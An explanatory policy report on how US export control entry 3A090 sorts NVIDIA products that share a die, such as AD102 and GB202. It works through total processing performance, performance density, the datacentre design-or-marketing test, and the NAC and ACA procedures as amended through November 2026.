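# Compute thresholds based on chip specifications, and chips shared between gaming and datacentre products

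## What does it mean for gaming and datacentre products to share a chip?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for games. AI also needs this kind of hardware, because its core operations reduce to multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Governments, above all the US government, now restrict who may buy the chips that train advanced AI, partly through numerical limits on chip specifications. NVIDIA, which dominates the market, uses some of the same chips in products for gamers, for engineers and film studios, and for datacentre operators.

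Two products share a chip, in the sense that matters for regulation, when they contain the same design of die. A factory prints many copies of a design onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cuts the wafer into dies. Customers buy a product, which is a die in its package together with memory, a circuit board, a cooler and software. The product tier is the market the maker sells it into (gaming, workstation or datacentre).

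### Chip, cluster and training run

Rules on computing power can limit three different quantities, and it is easy to mix them up.

A chip's performance is the number of floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part) it completes each second, written FLOP/s. The H100, a datacentre chip NVIDIA announced in 2022, reaches about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

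A cluster's capacity is also a rate, but it covers all the chips that work together as one system. In a data sheet from January 2026, NVIDIA advertises up to 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second from a server with eight graphics cards.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for thirty days perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A hundred of the same chips would take three hundred days to reach that total. A limit on the chip alone therefore doesn't limit training compute, since a developer can use more chips or run them for longer.

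*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is a good target for policy partly because it is easy to measure, report and verify. It defines AI chips as "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases" and recommends leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. Both the definition and the recommendation depend on being able to distinguish AI hardware from other hardware. This is fairly simple when datacentre products use their own chips, but much harder when datacentre and gaming cards share a die.

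### How a die becomes a product

GB202, the largest graphics die in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, shows how the process works. It covers 750 square millimetres and holds 92.2 billion transistors. The full design has 192 blocks of computing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* compares to the cores of an ordinary processor. Each SM contains 128 small cores for general arithmetic and four tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices.

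Manufacturing leaves defects, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose there is one defect per ten square centimetres (an assumed figure, since chipmakers don't publish the real ones). Then about 47% of 7.5-square-centimetre dies have no defects, and another 35% have exactly one. Throwing away all the dies with one defect would be very expensive. If the defect is inside an SM, the maker can switch that SM off and sell the die with the others working.

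NVIDIA's gaming card, the RTX 5090, and its workstation card, the RTX PRO 6000, use the same die, which has 192 SMs. NVIDIA leaves 170 SMs active in every RTX 5090 and 188 in every RTX PRO 6000, so when it uses a die with 180 working SMs for an RTX 5090, it disables ten that work. The SMs are grouped into twelve larger clusters, and according to HWCooling's *Blackwell*, when NVIDIA disables a whole cluster, as it does in the RTX 5090, the card also loses that cluster's share of the units that output finished pixels. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* adds that the gaming card has 96 MB of the die's large on-chip cache, while the professional cards have the full 128 MB.

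After that come choices that have little to do with defects:

- **Clock speed and power.** The RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition runs at up to 2,617 MHz and draws 600 watts. The Max-Q version has the same active cores but runs at 2,280 MHz and draws 300 watts, which makes it easier to put several in one machine.
- **Memory.** The RTX 5090 carries 32 GB and the professional cards carry 96 GB, over a memory interface of the same width.
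- **Cooling and connectors.** The Server Edition has no fan and relies on the airflow of the server around it. It does have four display sockets, but Puget Systems' *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition 96GB* notes that they don't work as shipped, because NVIDIA regards the card as datacentre equipment.
- **Drivers and other software.** Drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a card, and paid software support vary with the tier. On the RTX PRO 6000, for instance, an owner can split one GPU into as many as four isolated parts, each with its own memory, and give them to different users.

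NVIDIA then sets a price. Apart from the disabled units, a GB202 die in a gaming card is physically identical to one in a server.

### Why makers reuse a die

Companies use the same chip in different products partly to spread the cost of design. Designing a die with 92 billion transistors and preparing a factory to make it costs roughly the same whether the company sells ten thousand copies or ten million. Gamers buy in volume, so they help pay for a design that workstation and server buyers would otherwise fund alone.

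Yield, the share of dies that a maker can sell, is another reason to use one chip in several products. The maker can put its best dies into the expensive cards and still use the others elsewhere. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that smaller dies generally give higher yields, so this matters most for large dies.

The third reason is that some buyers will pay much more than others. The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. The RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card from 2022, launched at $6,799, according to CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM*. The older card cost more than three times as much, despite having fewer active cores and slower memory. Part of the gap reflects its extra 16 GB of memory and the software and support that business customers get and gamers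 don't, but the memory seems unlikely to explain most of it.

NVIDIA can charge businesses more only if they can't simply buy the cheaper gaming card. It therefore has commercial reasons to keep the tiers apart, and some of the differences a regulator might want to rely on probably exist to protect prices. NVIDIA can change these differences with its next product.

### Number formats, sums and skipped zeros

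Comparing these products means knowing what their advertised speeds count, and the answer varies a lot.

A computer stores each number in a format with a fixed number of bits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. BF16 also uses 16 bits, but it is less precise than FP16 and covers a wider range of values. Shorter formats need less memory and simpler circuits. NVIDIA (2022) stated in its introduction to the H100 that FP8 halves storage and doubles speed compared with 16-bit formats.

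A tensor core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products to a running sum. Each multiplication and its addition are together called a multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. The first tensor cores, in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates. The inputs and the running sum can have different number formats, so a full description of a chip's speed has to give both. The precision of the sum is called the accumulation precision.

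The precision of the sum matters because each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication may add up thousands of products. FP16 can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but not 2,049. If you start at zero and keep adding 1, an FP16 sum gets stuck at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down. An FP32 sum doesn't get stuck until about 16.8 million. Training adds up many small corrections, so developers usually multiply in 16 bits and sum in 32. NVIDIA lists FP16 with FP32 accumulation as the training mode of its first tensor cores.

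The figures also depend on whether the chip can skip zeros. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to do this when at least two in every four consecutive values are zero. NVIDIA advertises a "sparse" rate for such matrices, usually twice the "dense" rate for ordinary ones. Most training uses ordinary matrices, so the dense rate is the one to compare.

### One die, several products

All rates in the table below are dense rates, in trillions of operations per second. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for 16-bit sums and the second is for 32-bit sums. The figures for the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 come from NVIDIA's Blackwell gaming paper, those for the RTX 6000 Ada and the two RTX PRO workstation cards from the professional edition of that paper, and those for the L40 from NVIDIA's paper on the earlier Ada generation. The L40S figures come from ServeTheHome, and the Server Edition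 figures from NVIDIA's data sheet. The H100 figures come mostly from NVIDIA's product page, which lists sparse rates, so the table shows half those rates. PCIe is the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer; NVLink is NVIDIA's much faster direct link between GPUs.

| Die | Product and tier | Active cores | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect | 16-bit, dense | FP8, dense | FP4, dense |
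|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD102 | RTX 4090, gaming | 16,384 | 24 GB | 1,008 | PCIe 4.0 | 330.3 / 165.2 | 660.6 / 330.3 | none |
| AD102 | RTX 6000 Ada, workstation | 18,176 | 48 GB | 960 | PCIe 4.0 | 364 / 364 | 728.5 / 728.5 | none |
| AD102 | L40, datacentre | 18,176 | 48 GB | 864 | PCIe 4.0 | 181 | 362 | none |
| AD102 | L40S, datacentre | 18,176 | 48 GB | 864 | PCIe 4.0 | 366.5 / 366.5 | 733 (16-bit sums) | none |
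| GB202 | RTX 5090, gaming | 21,760 | 32 GB | 1,792 | PCIe 5.0 | 419 / 209.5 | 838 / 419 | 1,676 |
| GB202 | RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | 24,064 | 96 GB | 1,792 | PCIe 5.0 | 503.8 / 503.8 | 1,007.6 / 1,007.6 | 2,015.2 |
| GB202 | RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, workstation | 24,064 | 96 GB | 1,792 | PCIe 5.0 | 438.9 / 438.9 | 877.9 / 877.9 | 1,755.7 |
| GB202 | RTX PRO 6000 Server, datacentre | 24,064 | 96 GB | 1,597 | PCIe 5.0 | not given | not given | about 2,000 |
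| GH100 | H100 SXM, datacentre | 16,896 | 80 GB | 3,350 | NVLink (900 GB/s), PCIe 5.0 | 989.5 | 1,979 | none |

NVIDIA gives a single figure for the Server Edition, 4,000 trillion FP4 operations a second, and doesn't say whether it is dense or sparse. It advertises the same figure for the Workstation Edition and states in a footnote that this assumes sparsity, so the Server Edition's dense FP4 rate must be near 2,000 trillion. The Server Edition's general arithmetic speed is about 5% below the Workstation Edition's, and scaling by that difference would put its dense 16-bit rate at roughly 480 trillion operations a second.

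None of the products in the table uses all the cores on its die. A full AD102 has 18,432 cores and a full GB202 has 24,576, and even the most expensive cards use slightly fewer.

### The half rate on gaming cards

The RTX 5090 reaches 83% of the speed of the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition with 16-bit sums. Its fewer active SMs and lower clock account for the whole difference. With 32-bit sums, it reaches only 42%.

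The RTX 5090 has 680 active tensor cores and a clock of 2.407 GHz, so its 419 trillion operations a second with 16-bit sums work out at 128 multiply-accumulates per tensor core per clock cycle. The workstation card, with 752 tensor cores at 2.617 GHz, also works out at 128. With 32-bit sums, the workstation card stays at 128 and the gaming card drops to 64. Both cards use the same die, so the design can run at the full rate, and NVIDIA chose to halve it for the gaming product. The RTX 4090's rate is halved in the same way compared with the RTX 6000 Ada.

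The half rate slows training that uses 16-bit or FP8 formats with 32-bit sums, but not FP4, where the RTX 5090 gets its full 1,676 trillion operations a second even with 32-bit sums. It will matter less if developers move more of their training to 4-bit formats. It already has little effect on running a finished model, which often works well with short numbers.

The advertised performance figure doesn't show the half rate either. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 trillion AI operations a second. The card's dense rate for 16-bit training with 32-bit sums is 209.5 trillion, a sixteenth of that. Sparsity, the step from FP4 to FP8, the step from FP8 to 16 bits, and 32-bit accumulation each account for a factor of two. A rule has to specify which of these rates it uses. The US measure, total processing performance, takes the highest dense result over all formats, so a slower mode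 doesn't lower a card's score.

NVIDIA's own figures can be off by a factor of two. Its Ada paper lists the RTX 4090 at 660.6 trillion FP8 operations a second with 32-bit accumulation, but its later Blackwell paper gives 330.3 trillion for the same entry. The table uses the later figure, which fits the pattern of the other formats.

The L40 is a datacentre card, but its published tensor-core rates for 16-bit and FP8 work are about half those of the L40S. The two cards have the same die, number of active cores, memory and bandwidth, and their general FP32 speeds are almost equal. The L40S can draw 350 watts and the L40 300, a difference too small to explain the doubling. In 16-bit training work, the L40's published rate of 181 trillion operations a second is barely above the gaming card's 165.2 trillion. A slow tensor-core setting is therefore not a reliable sign of a gaming product, and a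 maker can change a die's rated speed by a factor of two within one product tier.

### Dies with no gaming version

The H100 uses a die called GH100, which NVIDIA doesn't sell to gamers. NVIDIA says it built the H100 mainly for AI, scientific computing and data analysis. It would make a poor gaming card, because only two of the 66 active pairs of SMs in its fastest version can run graphics programs. Manufacturing still produces defects, and NVIDIA still sorts the dies into different products. The full die has 144 SMs, of which the version with the fastest links uses 132 and the version that fits an ordinary slot uses 114. But all of these products are for datacentres, so a rule that covers the die doesn't affect anything a gamer would want.

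The best GB202 card, the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition, is closer to the H100 than one might expect from a card built on a gaming chip. It has more memory than the H100 and about half the dense 16-bit throughput. It falls further behind in how fast it can exchange data with other GPUs, which matters for large training runs. A later section discusses this difference.

When the H100 appeared, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* described it as a move away from one architecture for everything and towards separate designs for graphics and datacentres. NVIDIA has kept its most powerful datacentre chips separate, but less powerful datacentre products still share chips with gaming cards. In *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, Gupte presents the GB202 server card on NVIDIA's behalf as a datacentre GPU for both AI and graphics, and compares it with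 its predecessor, the L40S. The name "Blackwell" covers both GB202 and the larger datacentre processors that NVIDIA assembles from more than one die, so knowing a product's architecture is not enough to tell whether it shares a chip with a gaming card.

The newest generation hasn't changed this yet. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*, describes Rubin as an AI GPU with 336 billion transistors, more than three times as many as GB202. Rubin gaming cards are still only rumoured. Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, reported a leak that put them at least a year away, and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* (1 December 2026) was still based only on leaks. GB202 therefore appears to be the newest large die on sale in all three tiers, and it isn't publicly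 known whether a Rubin gaming die will also go into servers.

AMD and Intel, NVIDIA's main competitors in GPUs, also reuse dies, mostly between gaming and workstation cards. AMD uses its Radeon dies in both, but uses separate dies for its Instinct datacentre accelerators. Intel's Arc Pro workstation cards use dies from its Arc gaming cards. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the best datacentre GPUs from both companies have narrowed the performance gap with NVIDIA, but not enough to threaten its dominance. For now, then, the hard cases for a chip threshold are mainly NVIDIA's.

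## How does the US export rule sort products made from the same die?

The US government restricts exports of AI chips through entry 3A090 in its export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, gave the entry its present structure in October 2023. The first version, from 2022, also limited interconnect speed, but BIS dropped that criterion. NVIDIA had designed chips for China around it, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The 2023 version sorts chips by total processing performance, performance density, and whether the maker designed or marketed the product for datacentres.

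An exporter determines all three for the finished product, so products that share a die can fall into different legal classes.

### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

*TPP = dense operations per second, in trillions × bits per number*

The exporter does this calculation for every number format the chip supports and keeps the highest result. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, as in NVIDIA's figures.

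The RTX 4090 performs 330.3 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285. At 8 bits it performs 660.6 trillion, which gives the same score. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out, so one limit can cover chips built for different formats. A limit of 4,800 equals 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 600 trillion at 8 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits.

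BIS had already multiplied speed by bit length in 2022, but it hadn't defined an "operation". Commenters pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition either, so two exporters could calculate different scores for the same chip. BIS agreed, and worked out a more exact definition with one of its technical advisory committees. CSET considers the old and new measures extremely similar, apart from the extra detail on the calculation.

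Gaming cards run at half rate with 32-bit sums, but this doesn't lower their TPP because the score uses a chip's highest result. In that mode, the usual one for training, the RTX 4090 is less than half as fast as the L40S, yet their TPP scores are close, at about 5,285 and 5,864. If BIS counted only 16-bit work with 32-bit sums, the RTX 4090 would score 2,643, far below the limit.

TPP is therefore a ceiling on a chip's arithmetic speed in its best mode, and for gaming cards that ceiling is well above the speed most training would reach. Developers keep moving to shorter formats, and a reasonable argument for this measure is that BIS doesn't have to rewrite it each time they do.

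The score covers everything on one circuit board. CSET explains that if a maker puts several small chips on the same board, the exporter has to add up their scores.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the product's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies made on an advanced process count, which in practice usually means a process described as 16 nanometres or below. The exporter counts the whole area of each such die, including any on-chip cache, but not separate memory stacks. A Commerce Department official clarified both points at a briefing in November 2023, according to CSET.

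BIS added a density limit because buyers could otherwise get round a limit on single chips by buying more of a smaller one. NVIDIA's A100, a datacentre chip from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. A chip with a third of the A100's area and a third of its speed would have a TPP of only 1,664, but three of them could do as much arithmetic as one A100. The smaller chip's density would still be about 6.0, so a density limit would catch it even though a TPP limit of 4,800 would not.

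CSET argues that simply lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would have caught discontinued datacentre chips and ordinary gaming chips, neither of which the government wanted to control. NVIDIA's V100, a datacentre chip from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a die area of 815 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2.5. The L4, a small datacentre card from 2023, has a TPP of 1,936 and a die area of 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.6. Because of this difference in density, the V100 is outside 3A090 and the L4 is in its strictest class, even though their TPPs are almost the same.

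CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because newer designs fit more operations into the same area and usually use less energy per operation. The proxy works well for comparing the V100 with the L4, but less well for products that share a die, as the figures below show.

### The classes

3A090 has two classes for processors, 3A090.a for the most powerful chips and 3A090.b for a lower band. For some of these chips, BIS offers the Notified Advanced Computing exception (NAC), a lighter procedure than a full licence. The table gives the October 2023 thresholds, which the latest amendments do not appear to have changed.

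| TPP | Performance density | Designed or marketed for datacentres | Any other product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a, full licence | 3A090.a, NAC available |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a, full licence | not covered |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b, NAC available | not covered |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b, NAC available | not covered |
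| all lower results | | not covered | not covered |

"Not covered" means only that 3A090 doesn't apply. An exporter may still need a licence for other reasons, such as the buyer being on a US list of restricted companies. Whether a covered chip needs a licence depends partly on where it is going.

3A090 applies to products outside the datacentre category, such as gaming cards, only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, regardless of their density.

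### Two dies worked through

The table below applies these thresholds to products made from two NVIDIA dies of the same generation, AD102 and AD104. NVIDIA gives their areas as 608.5 and 294.5 square millimetres. The TPP scores come from NVIDIA's published dense rates, from half its sparse rates, or from the number of active cores and the clock speed. The last column gives the result for a shipment to China.

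| Die | Product | Tier | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD102 | L40 | datacentre | 2,896 | 4.8 | 3A090.b, NAC |
| AD102 | RTX 4090 D | gaming | 4,707 | 7.7 | not covered |
| AD102 | RTX 4090 | gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, NAC |
| AD102 | RTX 6000 Ada | workstation | 5,828 | 9.6 | 3A090.a; full licence or NAC, depending on the datacentre test |
| AD102 | L40S | datacentre | 5,864 | 9.6 | 3A090.a, full licence |
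| AD104 | RTX 4070 | gaming | 1,865 | 6.3 | not covered |
| AD104 | L4 | datacentre | 1,936 | 6.6 | 3A090.a, full licence |
| AD104 | RTX 4070 Ti | gaming | 2,566 | 8.7 | not covered |

AD104 is the simpler case. The RTX 4070 Ti has a third more total processing performance than the L4 and a higher performance density. However, a retailer can ship it to China without a licence under 3A090, while the L4 needs a full licence. The difference does not come from the silicon, because both products use the same die and the gaming card has slightly more of it enabled.

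Products made from the AD102 die fall into every possible category under the rule. 3A090 covers the L40 but not the RTX 4090 D, a model that NVIDIA cut down for China, even though the RTX 4090 D's TPP is 63% higher. The RTX 4090 has a still higher TPP and qualifies for the same lighter procedure as the L40.

The L4 and the L40 are both datacentre cards, but the L40 gets the lighter treatment despite its higher TPP, which seems the wrong way round. The L40's low tensor-core speed rating gives it a density of only 4.8, below the 5.92 limit. The L40S uses the same chip and differs mainly in that rating, but its density is 9.6. The limit therefore separates these two cards by speed rating, although it is supposed to separate newer chips from older ones.

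The newer GB202 die follows the same pattern as AD102. The RTX 5090 gaming card scores about 6,700 with a density of 8.9, so it is in 3A090.a but qualifies for NAC. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition scores roughly 8,000 and needs a full licence because it is a datacentre product. The difference in score has no legal effect, since both are above 4,800.

### What makes something a datacentre product?

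Under 3A090, a chip counts as a datacentre product if its maker designed *or* marketed it for use in datacentres. CSET describes what BIS and compliance lawyers look at:

- **Design.** Did the company build in features specific to datacentres, such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection?
- **Marketing.** Does the company promote the chip for datacentres in public material, such as a press release or data sheet?

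The rule treats a card as a datacentre product if its data sheet recommends it for datacentres, even if it has no special hardware. A card with datacentre hardware also counts, even if the maker never advertises it for datacentres.

The fanless RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is clearly a datacentre product, while CSET treats the RTX 4090, a gaming card with its own fans, as a non-datacentre product. Workstation cards are harder to classify because the market has three tiers and the rule has only two categories. An RTX 6000 Ada, for example, can go in an engineer's desktop computer or in a server rack. If its maker recommends it for both uses, the marketing half of the test seems to make it a datacentre product.

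3A090 refers to integrated circuits. CSET notes that US export regulations define this term very broadly, so that it can include several packaged chips on one board, although in everyday speech an integrated circuit is the die. CSET also classifies the RTX 4090 as a non-datacentre chip, even though the L40 has the same die, AD102. So in practice exporters apply the test to each product. If they applied it to the die, every AD102 product might count as a datacentre product, because NVIDIA markets some of them for datacentres. Testing by product is awkward at the factory, where the die has not yet been made into a product.

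The exporter normally classifies the product first, and can ask BIS for a formal classification. BIS itself examines the classification when an exporter wants to use the NAC exception. *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed the item. An exporter who concludes that a card is a non-datacentre product with a TPP below 4,800 doesn't have to notify anyone under 3A090, so BIS may never see the decisions that matter most for these cards.

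### Why judge the product and not the silicon?

Without the datacentre test, 3A090 would cover many ordinary gaming cards. The RTX 4070, which launched at $599 in 2023, has a TPP above 1,600 and a density above 5.92, so on those numbers alone it would need the same full licence as an H100. A shop would have had to apply to the US government to send one to a customer in Vietnam. Old chips can exceed the lower TPP threshold without being covered because their density is low, but new gaming cards are denser because they use the same advanced manufacturing as datacentre chips.

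BIS also wrote that the exclusion was meant to stop the expanded thresholds from covering more and more non-datacentre chips over time. More generally, it said it preferred focused controls, even if they are more complicated, because they restrict military uses without impairing civil trade.

The exclusion has a fixed upper limit, though, so it will exempt fewer gaming cards as they get faster. NVIDIA's second-best gaming card scored about 3,120 in the RTX 40 generation (the original RTX 4080) and about 3,600 in the RTX 50 generation (the RTX 5080). At that pace, the second-best card would reach the 4,800 limit in about two more generations. This projection uses only two cards, but the direction is clear enough. BIS will eventually have to raise the limit or accept that 3A090 covers more of the gaming market.

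The main objection to the test is that it depends on the seller's intentions, even though the security risk comes from how buyers use the product. A buyer who wants to train a model on RTX 4070 Ti cards doesn't need NVIDIA to recommend them for it. Marketing is also easy to change. If NVIDIA rewrote a data sheet, a card could move from "not covered" to the strictest class without any change to the hardware.

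BIS describes the chips eligible for NAC, including the fastest gaming cards, as less powerful than the top datacentre chips but still usable for large-scale AI training by someone with enough resources. The rule therefore places any gaming card that reaches a total processing performance of 4,800 in 3A090, however its maker markets it, and the government can use NAC to assess the risk before the card goes to China.

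This is a fairly good answer for the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but it doesn't help with the cards below them. An RTX 4070 Ti is below the upper limit and its exporter sends no notice, although it is faster than a datacentre card that needs a full licence. This gap matters if people can do serious training on large numbers of such cards, which later sections examine. BIS seems to have known that the line was rough. In the same 2023 rule, it asked for suggestions on how to identify more precisely which chips wouldn't raise concerns about large-scale training.

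### Was the RTX 4090 banned in 2023?

For a few weeks after BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023, it was unclear whether the rule covered the RTX 4090. NVIDIA told investors the same day that the licence requirement applied to the card, along with datacentre products such as the H100 and the L40S. A week later, NVIDIA reported that the government had brought part of the rule into force early, but the list of affected products didn't include the RTX 4090, so it was easy to conclude that the rule didn't cover the card.

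The rule took effect early only for datacentre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The rest of the rule, including its controls on the RTX 4090, took effect on 17 November.

The structure of the rule made the mistake more likely. The exclusion for non-datacentre chips has two conditions, and the RTX 4090 fails the second because its TPP is above 4,800. Someone who missed that condition might conclude that all gaming cards were exempt. NAC also gives the card a separate route from the H100, but a reader who looked only at 3A090.a might conclude that both needed the same licence. According to CSET, an RTX 4090 going to China needed an "expedited license", and at the time nobody outside the government knew what standard BIS would use to review it.

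The rule treats a gaming PC containing an RTX 4090 similarly to the card on its own, because a related entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain chips from 3A090. One commenter asked BIS to exempt civilian computers containing a single listed chip. BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the controls by shipping chips inside larger products.

### What NAC requires

NAC is an exception to the licence requirement, but for a shipment to China it works much like a short licence application. It covers the lower band of datacentre chips, such as the L40, and non-datacentre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090. The procedure in BIS's regulation, as last amended in 2024, goes like this:

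1. The exporter gets a written purchase order from the customer. Commercial samples don't need one.
2. At least 25 calendar days before shipping, the exporter notifies BIS. The notice gives the TPP and performance density, with the document on design and marketing described above.
3. BIS reviews the notice. In 2023, it said that it would do this together with the other agencies involved in export control.
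4. By the 25th day, BIS tells the exporter either that the shipment can go ahead under NAC or that it needs a full licence. An approval comes with a confirmation number, which the exporter includes in its export filing.

Exporters file the notice on the ordinary licence application form and enter "NAC" in one of the boxes, according to BIS's *License exceptions* guidance. The 25-day count stops if the US government runs out of appropriated funds, if a catastrophe affects government services, or if the filing system is down for several days.

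One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same customer, up to the quantity and value listed in it. Those figures can be estimates of future sales, but every shipment needs a purchase order.

The same notice applies to Macau and to all countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran). Some of these countries are also under wider sanctions that NAC can't override.

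Two other groups, D:1 and D:4, contain countries to which the US restricts exports for national security or missile technology reasons, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. Under the original 2023 rule, exporters could also use NAC for these countries, without notifying BIS. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) moved such shipments into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). An exporter using ACA needs a purchase order but doesn't have to notify BIS. ACA also covers transfers within China, so a Chinese distributor that has lawfully imported an RTX 4090 doesn't need to notify BIS again before passing it to a domestic customer. Other restrictions, such as those on military users, still apply.

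The 2024 change also closed a gap involving foreign subsidiaries. In its 2023 analysis, CSET said no licence was needed to sell an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam or a ByteDance subsidiary in the United Kingdom. Both sales would now need a notice, because NAC requires one for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the company is.

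### What still holds after November 2026

BIS has amended these rules several times since 2023, but the basic method of sorting chips seems to have stayed the same. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) revised 3A090.a and added a note to it. The changes mainly concern how factories should classify chips, which the next section covers.

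The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, would have had a bigger effect. It extended the licence requirement for 3A090.a to the whole world, as a correction by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) confirms. It also revised NAC and ACA, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. BIS never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

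For datacentre products going to China, the larger practical change came in January 2026. BIS had normally refused licences for chips in the strictest class, but *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some applications. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The L4, the L40S and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition are all far below both limits. The product must also be commercially available in the United States and be exported from there. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries. Requiring a full licence for one of these cards is therefore no longer close to a ban, though the exporter has to provide extensive certifications and documents.

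The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 mostly changes who needs a licence and hardly changes how chips are classified. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the rule's main measures: a control on overseas datacentres that serve Chinese companies, licence requirements for five more countries, stricter presumptions for chip factories, and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule. The agency's summary announces no new TPP or density thresholds and no change to the datacentre test. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also describes the new controls in terms of the existing 3A090 entry.

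The new requirement still affects gaming cards, since it applies to advanced chips in general. The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS's summary lists no similar exemption for gaming cards. The 2024 wording of ACA covers only D:1 and D:4, which don't include these five countries, so a distributor sending RTX 5090s to a shop in Singapore can't rely on it to avoid a licence.

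The datacentre control also limits the use of NAC, which generally can't override the part of the regulations where BIS placed the control. The control applies when an overseas datacentre provides more than a set total TPP to companies based in China or another D:5 country, and it covers processors in both 3A090 classes, including fast gaming cards. An exporter who knows that a shipment of RTX 5090s is going to such a datacentre therefore needs a licence, even though NVIDIA designed and marketed the cards for games.

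## How can a die be classified before it becomes a product?

The three criteria in 3A090 describe a finished product, but dies also cross borders before they are finished. NVIDIA designs its chips and has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. The foundry or a separate packaging company then tests and packages the dies, often in another country. US rules apply to these shipments even when the foundry is in Taiwan, because the rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American tools or software. So someone has to classify an AD102 die while it could still become either an RTX 4090 D, which 3A090 doesn't cover, or an L40S, which is in the strictest class.

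### Why a die has no fixed score

Total processing performance depends on how many units work and how fast they run, and the maker settles both only after testing the die. CSET notes that an unpackaged die can score higher than the product made from it, because makers often cut performance during testing and packaging. If all 18,432 cores of an AD102 ran at the RTX 4090's clock speed, the die would score about 5,950, while the RTX 4090 D scores 4,707. An exporter who classified dies by their potential performance would therefore put every AD102 above the 4,800 limit, including those that will become RTX 4090 Ds.

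A die's score understates the product's score when the package holds several dies. Two dies that score 3,000 each are both under the 4,800 threshold, but a product containing both scores 6,000.

A foundry has difficulty classifying a die from the design file it receives, which describes the shapes to print on each layer of the wafer. According to CSET, foundries don't have the technology to screen these files for TPP or performance density, so they rely mainly on what the customer tells them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says a contract may also forbid the foundry from analysing a confidential design. The file also doesn't show how a company will market the product.

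### The 2023 warning sign

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat it as a "red flag" if a product has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor. A company that sees a red flag has to investigate. It can question the customer or study the design more closely. If it still has doubts, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

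The flag applies only to products with both features. AD102 has 76.3 billion transistors, but the cards made from it use ordinary graphics memory, so the flag doesn't apply to any of them, even the L40S. The same is true of cards made from the larger GB202. The flag therefore works for chips like the H100 but doesn't cover the large dies that gaming and datacentre products share.

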